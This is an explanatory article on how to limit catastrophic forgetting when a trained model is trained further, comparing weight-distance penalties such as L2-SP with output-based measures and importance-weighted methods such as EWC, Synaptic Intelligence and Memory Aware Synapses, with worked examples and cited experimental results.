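# Deciding what to protect when a trained model is trained further: importance measured by weights and by outputs

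## Background: training a model further without losing what it can do

Developers often train an AI model further to add new facts, teach it a task or change how it behaves. This can also damage abilities the model already had. Researchers have studied this damage, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. One family of remedies adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. These methods differ mainly in whether they measure that movement by changes in the numbers inside the model or by changes in what the model produces.

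### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

Language models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), weights play an important part in determining the output for a given input, and training updates them repeatedly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. The letter θ usually stands for the whole list. We can picture a model as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight.

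A language model outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write text, software draws a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training also needs a measure of how bad the outputs are, called the loss. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, gives the usual loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next in the training text, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of 0.11 for that token, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30.

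The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Training repeats one small step many times:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples, and the rule has no term for the model's other abilities.

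A model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text. It is then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a much smaller dataset, often pairs of instructions and good answers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as training that starts from the pre-trained weights and may change all of them. Developers then usually align the model, using human preferences to shape its behaviour. In industry, the sequence can be much longer. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that tune a general model for a field such as healthcare or law, tune the result again for a single application, and keep updating it after release.

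Training of this kind is generally called continual learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. Learning incrementally is the difficult part, because the model has to add new learning to the old without overwriting it.

### Forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how much a network can forget when it is trained further, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They first trained a simple network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two, which included only two of the earlier sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. Within the first five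 rounds of this second training, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 the network answered none of the ones correctly. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because it is much more abrupt than in people, who lose some of a list of word pairs gradually when they learn a conflicting list.

Forgetting happens because a network of this type stores everything in one set of weights, which also lets it generalise. A step that improves the twos therefore changes weights that the ones depend on. Researchers had expected some interference. The effects of the many small updates for a new task on earlier tasks do not mostly cancel out, although van de Ven and colleagues recall that Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested in 1986 that they might. Lack of room doesn't explain the forgetting either, because a network that loses the first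 of two tasks when it learns them in sequence can master both when the examples are mixed together.

Forgetting is the fall in performance on earlier abilities after further training. It is commonly measured as the best score the model ever reached on an old task minus its present score, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains. If accuracy on a task was 0.90 after the first round of training, 0.93 after the second and 0.70 after the third, forgetting is 0.23. A low score on the old task need not mean that the material is permanently lost. Some networks that fail the old test completely can relearn the material very quickly, so French treats relearning time as a separate measure.

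Some authors, such as Hidekel and Raviv (2026) in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, instead define forgetting as the shift in the model's outputs on the old task, whether or not its answers get worse. For example, if a classifier's probability for the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its output has shifted but its answer is still correct. This shift is an example of drift, the general term for how far a model has moved from an earlier version of itself by some stated measure. Experiments are needed to determine how much drift reduces performance.

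It is hard to preserve a model's old abilities while it learns new ones, a tension that the literature calls the stability–plasticity dilemma. Stopping training would prevent forgetting, but the model would learn nothing new. Average scores can hide this trade-off. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a model with the reverse scores.

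### A penalty on drift

The most direct protection is replay: mixing old examples, or examples that a model has generated in their style, into the new training data. It requires the old data or a good substitute, and privacy rules or storage costs may rule that out. A penalty on drift starts from something that a developer already has, the earlier model. Training then minimises

L_new(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

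L_new is the loss on the new task. θ₀ is the weights of the reference model, the frozen earlier version that further training should stay close to. D is the drift from that reference, and λ is a number the developer chooses.

A larger λ gives more stability but less learning, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose that the weight's reference value is 1 and the best value for the new task is 3. The new-task loss grows with the square of the weight's distance from 3, and the drift grows at the same rate with the square of its distance from 1. The total is then smallest when the weight is (3 + λ) / (1 + λ). With λ = 0 the weight moves to 3, as in ordinary fine-tuning. With λ = 1 it stops at 2, and with λ = 9 it reaches only 1.2. The effect of λ also depends on the drift measure D that it multiplies, so the same λ can constrain training tightly under one definition of D and loosely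 under another.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that a good compromise between the old task and the new one is likely to exist in a large network. A network with many weights has many different settings of them that perform equally well on a task, so there is probably a solution to the new task near the solution to the old one. This is a reason to search close to the reference, but it does not establish how to measure closeness, and the argument gets weaker the more the new task requires behaviour that conflicts with the old.

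The reference is usually the model from the start of the new round of training, but a developer may use an older version or several versions at once. When training on a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues use two penalties to keep the model near its settings after the first task and after the second. If each penalty is a sum of squares, the two add up to a single penalty of the same kind.

### Drift of what?

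The simplest answer treats all weights alike. Drift is the sum of squared differences between the new weights and the old:

D = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

This is the weight distance. Hidekel and Raviv multiply it by one half, which only rescales λ. Computing the distance requires no data from the old task and no knowledge of what any weight does.

A different answer attaches an importance score sᵢ to each weight:

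D = Σᵢ sᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare such a penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, stiff for the weights that matter to the old task and slack for the rest. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, takes its scores from the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how small weight changes affect the model's output distribution. If every score equals 1, the formula reduces to plain weight distance. Scores can also form a full matrix S. Drift is then (θ − θ₀)ᵀ S (θ − θ₀), and the penalty can account for weights that are harmless to move one at a time but harmful to move together. How well the penalty works depends on the scores, and van de Ven and colleagues warn that these are very hard to estimate correctly because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complex.

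The remaining answer leaves the weights out and looks at what the model does. An output penalty runs the reference model and the new model on the same inputs and measures how far their outputs differ:

D = average over x of d( f_θ(x), f_θ₀(x) )

Here f_θ(x) is the output for input x under weights θ, and d is some measure of the difference between two outputs. The inputs x are the comparison inputs, which van de Ven and colleagues call anchor points. This penalty allows the weights to change by any amount as long as the outputs on those inputs stay the same. Researchers often call the frozen old model the teacher and the model being trained the student. Jiang and colleagues include a variant that compares the models' intermediate representations, the values passed between layers, as well as or instead of the final outputs.

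A penalty on changes to weights protects the right weights only if its importance scores identify the ones an ability depends on. A penalty on changes to outputs protects the model's behaviour on chosen inputs, so deciding what to protect means deciding what to compare between the original model and the one being trained.

### KL divergence

Since the output of a language model is a probability distribution, an output penalty needs a way to say how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of possible answers it is

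KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

with the sum running over all answers a. In words: take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each answer, and average these logarithms using the probabilities in P. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after fine-tuning the new model gives 0.8 and 0.2. The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

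0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 ≈ 0.037 nats

The reverse KL averages over the new model's outputs:

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044 nats

KL divergence therefore depends on which model comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The gap between the two directions is small in this example but can be large. If the new model had instead almost dropped the less likely answer, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the forward KL would be about 0.37 nats and the reverse only about 0.10. Forward KL rises sharply when the new model abandons something the reference model used to produce, while reverse KL rises sharply when the new model starts to produce something the reference model almost never did.

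For a language model, forward and reverse KL can both be calculated from the probabilities of the next token at each position in a text. There are too many possible whole replies to list, so trainers estimate the average over replies from samples. These samples must come from the reference model for forward KL and from the new model for reverse KL.

### The Jacobian and LoRA

The Jacobian, J, describes how a model's outputs change when its weights change. It is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. For example, if a model has the single output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the input is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0.1, its Jacobian is the row (3, 0.1), so raising w₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while raising w₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.001. If all the weights change by a small amount δ, the outputs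 change by approximately Jδ. This is exact when the outputs are a linear function of the weights, as in the example, but in a deep network it holds only near the weights at which J was computed.

The sum of the squared output changes is then about δᵀJᵀJδ. This is the importance-weighted penalty with JᵀJ as the matrix of scores, so for small movements a penalty on weights can approximate a penalty on outputs. But with 175 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the Jacobian for a single position in a text has almost nine quadrillion entries, so practical methods use approximations.

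LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits which numbers training can change. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA, apart from a constant scaling factor on the added part. Training updates only B and A. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, where B has four columns and A has four rows, B and A together hold fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the reference, and removing the added part at any later time restores the reference. Freezing W₀ does not by itself keep the model close to the reference, though, because the layer uses the whole sum and nothing in the LoRA formula limits how large BA can grow.

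## Why distance between weights misjudges a change in behaviour

The simplest penalty on drift is the sum of squared differences between the new weights and the starting ones. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, called it L2-SP (SP for "starting point") and proposed it as a replacement for weight decay. Weight decay, a common penalty, pulls every weight towards zero, so during fine-tuning it pulls the model away from what it learned in pre-training. L2-SP adds λ/2 times the sum of squared differences to the new-task loss, which pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values instead.

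Li and colleagues took image-recognition networks pre-trained on large collections of objects or scenes and fine-tuned them on smaller tasks, such as telling apart 67 kinds of indoor scene. Accuracy on the indoor scenes was 79.6% with weight decay and 84.2% with L2-SP. They then restored the original output layer and tested the fine-tuned networks on their original task. Across four experiments, accuracy on the original task had fallen by 14.1 to 24.1 percentage points with weight decay and by 3.6 to 5.3 with L2-SP. Adding importance scores to L2-SP reduced the drop by at most another 0.6 points.

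Researchers still use the penalty. *SelfAdapt* (2025) applies it to a network that outlines cells in microscope images. In language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds it to the training objective to keep the model near its pre-trained weights, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies both the penalty and a variant based on absolute differences in full fine-tuning.

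L2-SP pulls every weight toward its reference value with the same strength, so how far a weight moves depends on how much moving it improves performance on the new task. In a simplified analysis by Li and colleagues, the model moves h / (h + λ) of the way from the reference to the new task's optimum in a given direction. Here λ is the strength of the pull, and h is the curvature of the new-task loss in that direction, meaning how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. With λ = 1, the model moves 90% of the way if h is 9 and about 9% if h is 0.1. The fraction does not depend on how the move affects the old task.

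Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, show that this uniform pull can hurt performance. They fine-tuned an image model on clip art and tested it on clip art and on other kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches. Without a penalty, the model ended at a distance of 0.59 from its starting weights and scored 79.9% on clip art and 41.3% on the other pictures. The strongest L2-SP penalty cut the distance to 0.03, but the scores fell to 27.3% and 14.9%. No intermediate penalty raised the score on the other pictures above 41.8%.

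Their alternative, Selective Projection Decay, treats each layer separately. At every step, it pulls a layer back towards its starting weights only if the gradient of the new task would also carry it that way. At the method's strongest setting, the model scored 81.2% on clip art and 45.7% on the other kinds of picture. Each method also produced a model at the same distance, 0.34. The L2-SP model scored 41.1% on the other kinds of picture, and the selective version scored 45.3%. Since the distance was the same, the difference in scores must come from which weights moved and in what direction.

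### A network with two weights

A very small network is enough to show how weight distance goes wrong. Its output is

w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

where relu, a function that many networks apply between layers, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The reference weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so the network outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| New weights (w₁, w₂) | Distance from (1, 1) | Sum of squared differences | Output for positive x |
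|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.25 | x |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.21x |

Moving the weights to (2, 0.5) leaves every output unchanged, while moving them to (1.1, 1.1) raises every positive output by 21%. Yet the L2-SP penalty is more than 60 times larger for the first move.

### Symmetries and unequal sensitivity

Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for activation functions like relu: the network computes the same thing if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. That number can be as large as we like, so the distance between weights can grow without limit while behaviour stays the same.

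Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also changes the list of weights but not the function. Language models often use smoother functions than relu, but they have symmetries too. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes symmetries such as rescaling just before a normalisation step and adding the same constant to all the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

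Symmetries make weight distance nearly useless for comparing separately trained models. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports on 50 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on the same number-theory problem. Pairs of these models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, although large barriers separated them in weight space.

Exact symmetries matter less when training starts from the reference. At (1, 1) the two weights of the small network have equal gradients, so ordinary gradient descent keeps them equal and can reach (1.1, 1.1) but not (2, 0.5). Neurons are also unlikely to swap places during a short round of fine-tuning.

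Many other weight changes are harmless because they alter the network's function without changing its outputs on real data. For example, a neuron's incoming weights can often change freely in ways that affect only inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, mapped large regions of such harmless changes in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In one network, the median distance the weights could move inside the region before the outputs changed noticeably was about 300 times the distance in a random direction.

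Models trained from the same checkpoint can end up with weights that are far apart and still perform equally well. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of copies of an image network from the same early checkpoint, changing only the random order and random alterations of the training images. The distance between two finished copies was more than half the distance the network travels during its whole training, yet every network on the straight line between them reached full accuracy. A penalty on weight distance would have treated this gap as a very large change. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal outputs, however, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

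Conversely, a small movement in the weights can have a large effect, because a model's behaviour is more sensitive to some weights than to others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. In five other models they set the two largest weights to zero, and almost nothing changed. The size of a weight was a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, were bigger than those of OLMo-1B, at 0.83, but removing them did no damage, while removing two weights from OLMo-1B reduced it to near guessing.

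### Function distance

We can avoid both errors by measuring behaviour itself. Function distance is the average squared difference between the outputs of two networks f and g over a chosen distribution of inputs:

average over x of |f(x) − g(x)|²

If every input to the two-weight network is x = 1, this average is 0 for the move to (2, 0.5) and 0.21², or about 0.044, for the move to (1.1, 1.1), so it correctly ranks the second move as the larger change in behaviour. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) takes the square root of the average, as with ordinary distance. *LLM DNA* (2025) defines a similar distance for language models, using a random sample of prompts and numerical representations of the replies' meanings.

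With J(x) as the Jacobian for input x, the function distance for a small weight change δ is approximately

average over x of |J(x)δ|²

which is the squared length of Jacobian × weight change. Raghavan and Thomson (2020), in *Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics*, use this quantity to measure short steps between networks. At the reference, the Jacobian of the two-weight network is (x, x) for positive x. A step of (0.01, 0.01) should therefore change the output by 0.02x, and a step of (0.01, −0.01), which is equally long, should not change it at all. The true changes are 0.0201x and −0.0001x.

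The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger steps. For the move to (2, 0.5), δ is (1, −0.5), and the Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.5x, but the true change is zero. The Jacobian omits the product of the two weight changes, which contributes −0.5x and cancels the predicted rise. In bigger networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that interactions between changes in different layers account for most of the error in the Jacobian's predictions throughout training. An importance score computed from the Jacobian at the reference also becomes less reliable as the model moves away from the reference.

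There is good evidence for a local approximation of this type in language models, though it comes from changing activations (the values passed between layers) rather than weights. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested 11 models with up to 1.5 billion weights and reports a median ratio of 1.000 between the predicted and measured change in output for small changes to activations.

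### Measurements during training

Benjamin and colleagues tracked both distances while training a convolutional network (a standard design for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured each distance across single updates, between epochs (full passes through the training data), and from the network's random starting point.

Early in training, a given change in the weights came with a large change in outputs. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell, settling around epoch 60, at about the time the test error stopped improving. Both the weights and the outputs kept changing after that point. The ratio also changed during training without weight decay and batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network.

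For most of training, the distance the weights moved between one epoch and the next was negatively correlated with the change in outputs. Measured from the starting point, the two distances had a clear positive relationship, but its slope changed as training went on. A fixed limit on weight distance would therefore have allowed very different amounts of behavioural change at different stages. This is probably less of a problem in fine-tuning, because the ratio of output change to weight change may already have settled in a trained network, though a new task could shift it again.

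A separate comparison used three networks of the same kind, each trained from a different random starting point. Their weights began far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs began almost the same and followed nearly the same path until late in training.

A few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate function distance to within a few percent, though the distance between epochs took nearly 1,000. Needing so few examples made function distance practical as a training penalty, which Benjamin and colleagues also tried.

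Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, made a similar comparison late in the pre-training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. To measure changes in behaviour, they estimated the KL divergence between checkpoints from the probabilities that each one gave to 10,000 texts. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, when the stretch of training was ten times as long, the squared weight distance was about 8 times as large, but the KL divergence was only about 1.6 times as large. In the largest version, with 6.9 billion weights, the squared weight distance grew by a similar factor, while the KL divergence roughly doubled.

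Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, citing permutations of neurons. Directions in weight space that barely change the outputs seem to me to explain gradual drift better than neurons swapping places, but their measurements cannot distinguish the two explanations. The result also describes a model that continues to train on the same kind of text. Fine-tuning changes outputs much more. The median KL divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 bits per byte of text, against 0.01 to 0.05 between neighbouring checkpoints late in training.

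### The case for weight distance

Weight distance needs no old data, and it also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Suppose all the comparison inputs for the two-weight network are negative. The network outputs zero for each of them before and after a move to (5, 5), so the function distance is zero, even though the move multiplies every positive output by 25. The weight distance is 5.66, so L2-SP would penalise the move heavily.

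How useful this wider coverage is depends on how often a change that is harmless on the tested inputs does damage elsewhere. Such damage was rare in Lanzillotta and Hofmann's digit networks. They found the directions in the hidden layers that left outputs unchanged on 10,000 images, then added 10,000 new images of the same kind. Between 93.8% and 99.0% of these directions remained harmless, and the figure was similar when they added photographs of house numbers. But the directions used in fine-tuning are not random, and the few percent that did not remain harmless could include the ones a new task uses.

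Weight distance is also more informative among closely related models than among models in general. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes 36 models made by blending the weights of Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, all with about seven billion weights. The blends formed a grid in weight space that mapped continuously into the space of outputs, most faithfully for models near one another. Together with the clean relationship that Benjamin and colleagues found when measuring from the starting point, this supports using weight distance as a rough warning within a single training run. Weight distance is a much weaker basis for choosing between two runs, as the two clip-art models at a distance of 0.34 illustrate.

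## How importance scores for single weights are computed

Plain weight distance treats every weight as equally important, and importance scores are meant to correct this. The best-known method for computing them is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, whose penalty pulls weights back toward their old values like a spring.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The developer first trains the model on the old task as usual and keeps a copy of the finished weights, θ*. The next step is to run the old examples through the trained model and compute, for each one, the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. The score of weight i is the average square of its entry in that gradient:

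Fᵢ = average over x, and over answers y drawn from the model, of ( ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ )²

These scores are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, the average product of their two gradient entries. The developer stores Fᵢ next to θ*ᵢ and no longer needs the old data. Training on the new task then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

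Suppose a model has a single weight w and answers "yes" with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). The slope of the log-probability with respect to w is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no", and the importance score is the average of the squared slope. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If p is 0.5, the score is 0.25, because the same small change in w then shifts the probabilities much more.

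Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by applying one fixed random shuffle to the pixels of every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second well. With EWC, it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title and also found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, although the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

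In a harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in random order, returning to earlier games. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, awarded for human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but did not match ten networks trained separately. The agents also kept a short-term replay memory for each game and a few game-specific weights, so the result was not due to EWC alone.

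### Why the penalty estimates a change in outputs

EWC's penalty contains only weights, but its scores come from the model's outputs. The two are connected through how far the outputs move when the weights change by a small amount δ. We can measure this movement with the forward KL from the reference to the new model, averaged over the old inputs. *FAdam* (2024) and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) both expand this KL in powers of δ.

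The constant term is zero, because the two models are identical when δ = 0.

The first-order term contains the average of ∇ log p over the model's own answers. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, weighting each answer by its probability p cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of ∇p over all answers. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so this term is zero too.

The second-order term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is minus the average of the second derivatives of log p. Differentiating ∇p / p once more gives

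∇² log p = ∇²p / p − (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ

The first part averages to zero, again because the probabilities sum to 1. The second part averages to −F, so H = F and

KL(reference ‖ new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

If we keep only the diagonal of F, the right-hand side becomes ½ Σ Fᵢδᵢ², which is the EWC penalty with λ = 1.

Protecting weights and protecting outputs are therefore less different than they sound. EWC measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights once, at the old weights, and extrapolates from there, while an output penalty requires running both models again at every step. EWC also depends on its inputs in the same way as an output penalty does. If every old input to the two-weight network w₂ · relu(w₁ · x) were negative, both weights would have an importance score of zero, and EWC would let them move freely.

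Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead derived the penalty from Bayesian statistics. EWC approximates the probability distribution over the weights, given the old data, by a bell curve centred on θ*. The Fisher information determines how narrow the curve is in each direction. In this derivation, the penalty is a proxy for the old task's loss. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) calls the proxy "locally correct", and its derivation assumes that the model predicts the old task almost perfectly. The KL derivation doesn't need this assumption, so the penalty is better justified as a way to preserve the old model's outputs than as a way to preserve its performance on the old task.

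### More than two tasks

Huszár showed that EWC counts early tasks twice because it adds a separate penalty for each earlier task. Training on task B already pulls the weights towards their values after task A, so keeping a separate penalty for A in later training applies the same pull again.

A single weight is enough to show the effect. Let task A have the loss ½θ² and task B the loss ½(θ − 1)². Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with a penalty of ½θ² ends at 0.5, which is also the best compromise between the two tasks. If the model is then trained on a third task that doesn't depend on this weight, the two penalties, ½θ² and ½(θ − 0.5)², pull the weight back to 0.25, which favours task A although nothing new has been learned. Huszár's correction is to use a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the scores of all earlier tasks added together. In this example the penalty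 is (θ − 0.5)², which keeps the weight at 0.5. Huszár notes that a developer who tunes λ separately for each task might never notice the bias.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned this into online EWC. It keeps one set of reference weights and one running set of scores, which it updates after each task:

F*ₖ = γ F*ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ

The next task's penalty uses γF*ₖ. With γ = 0.9, the scores from ten tasks back shrink to about 35% of their original size. Storage no longer grows with the number of tasks, and the model forgets old tasks gradually, which leaves room for new ones. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's scores before adding them, since otherwise a task with a large Fisher matrix would get more protection than the others. Because the penalty has a single centre, nothing ties the weights to the values they had after the oldest tasks, and the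 model performs worse on those tasks as a result.

### Synaptic Intelligence

EWC needs an extra pass over the old data once training has finished. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed collecting the scores during training instead. At every step, each weight contributes to the change in the loss by roughly its gradient times its movement. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) adds up these contributions along the whole training path:

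ωᵢ = − Σₜ gᵢ(t) · Δθᵢ(t)

The minus sign makes ωᵢ positive when the weight helped to reduce the loss. Summed over all weights, the contributions come to approximately the total fall in the loss. SI then divides by the square of the distance the weight travelled:

Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / ( (θᵢ(end) − θᵢ(start))² + ξ )

Here ξ is a small constant that keeps the score from becoming very large when a weight has barely changed. The penalty on the new task is c Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², where c plays the same role as λ.

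Dividing a weight's share of the fall in loss by the squared distance it moved gives a measure of curvature. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½h(θ − θ*)² and training moves the weight a distance d to reach θ*. The loss falls by ½hd², and dividing by d² leaves h/2, half the curvature. With the penalty strength c = 1 and the damping constant ξ close to zero, the penalty is then ½h(θ − θ*)², which equals the old loss. When weights interact, Zenke and colleagues recover the curvature only in special cases or on average over random starting points.

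SI has a practical drawback for fine-tuning, because a developer who starts from someone else's finished model does not have its training path. The developer could start computing scores during their own first round of training, but a pre-trained network may rely heavily on weights that hardly move in that round, and SI would underestimate their importance. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Memory Aware Synapses* and proposed a score that can be computed for any finished model.

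### Memory Aware Synapses

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) asks how strongly the output responds to each weight. With f(x) as the vector of outputs, the score is the average size of the output's gradient. A network with many outputs would need a separate gradient calculation for each, so Aljundi and colleagues use the squared length of the output vector, which is a single number:

Ωᵢ = average over x of | ∂ ‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

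In the experiments, using the squared length instead of the full output vector made almost no difference: the drop on the first task averaged 0.50 percentage points with the squared length and 0.51 with the full vector. In principle, though, the squared length can miss a weight that affects the outputs. If the outputs for some input are (1, 0), a weight that affects only the second output gets a score of zero from that input, because a small change in the second output leaves the squared length almost unchanged.

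The formula doesn't use labels, so a developer can compute the scores on any inputs, including those the model receives after release. Aljundi and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on pairs of tasks, such as flowers and then birds. Without protection, accuracy on the first task fell by 7.9 to 13.2 points. It fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points with SI, 0.8 to 1.6 with EWC and 0.4 to 1.4 with MAS, and the three methods ended within one point of each other on the second task. In a sequence of eight tasks, they computed the scores from images of a single kind of flower. Accuracy fell by 2% on that flower and 8% on the flower task as a whole. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when the scores were not limited to that flower.

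Other measures of importance can rank weights differently from sensitivity, as the two-weight network shows. Take w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and x = 1, which give an output of 1. By magnitude, w₁ is more important. But the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of w₁ and by 2 for each unit of w₂, so the squared sensitivities are 0.25 and 4, which makes w₂ sixteen times as important by that measure. If importance is instead the effect of deleting a weight, the two tie, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero.

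Sensitivity and deletion are consistent once we include how far each weight moves. A quadratic penalty multiplies each weight's score by the square of the distance it moves. Deleting w₁ moves it by 2, so the penalty is 0.25 × 2² = 1. Deleting w₂ moves it by 0.5, so the penalty is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Both match the true squared change in the output. A high score therefore means that even a small change to the weight brings a relatively large penalty, but removing that weight doesn't necessarily do the most damage.

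### What the three scores have in common

EWC, SI and MAS start from different ideas but may work for the same reason. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) argues that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher score that EWC uses.

If the outputs are probabilities and the model is confident, the highest probability dominates the squared length of the output. The gradient of the squared length is then about twice the gradient of that answer's log-probability. MAS in effect averages the absolute value of this gradient, while the Fisher score averages its square. If the gradients are spread around zero in a bell curve, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square, so MAS scores are roughly proportional to the square roots of Fisher scores. The two-weight network outputs a plain number instead of probabilities,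 but the pattern is similar. At (2, 0.5), its MAS scores are 1 and 4, a ratio of four, while its squared sensitivities have a ratio of sixteen.

SI's scores are related to the Fisher score because of an error in how SI estimates importance. Training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the result is the true gradient g plus noise σ. SI uses this noisy gradient both to move the weight and to estimate how much the move reduced the loss. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, it records (g + σ)², whose average exceeds the correct value, g², by the average of σ². Zenke and colleagues knew that SI overestimates, and they set the penalty strength c below 1 to compensate. Benzing found that the noise term is five to six times as large as the part SI is meant to measure. SI's experiments used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by √v, where v is a running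 average of squared gradients. The sum of squared gradients divided by √v is roughly proportional to √v, and v is a rough estimate of the Fisher score.

Benzing tested this by splitting SI into its two parts. One version used independent batches for the movement and the credit, which removes the bias. The other kept only the bias, which should be meaningless under SI's original rationale. The tasks were ten pixel-shuffled versions of the digits and six sets of small photographs with ten classes each (Split CIFAR).

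| Score | Average accuracy, shuffled digits (%) | Average accuracy, Split CIFAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
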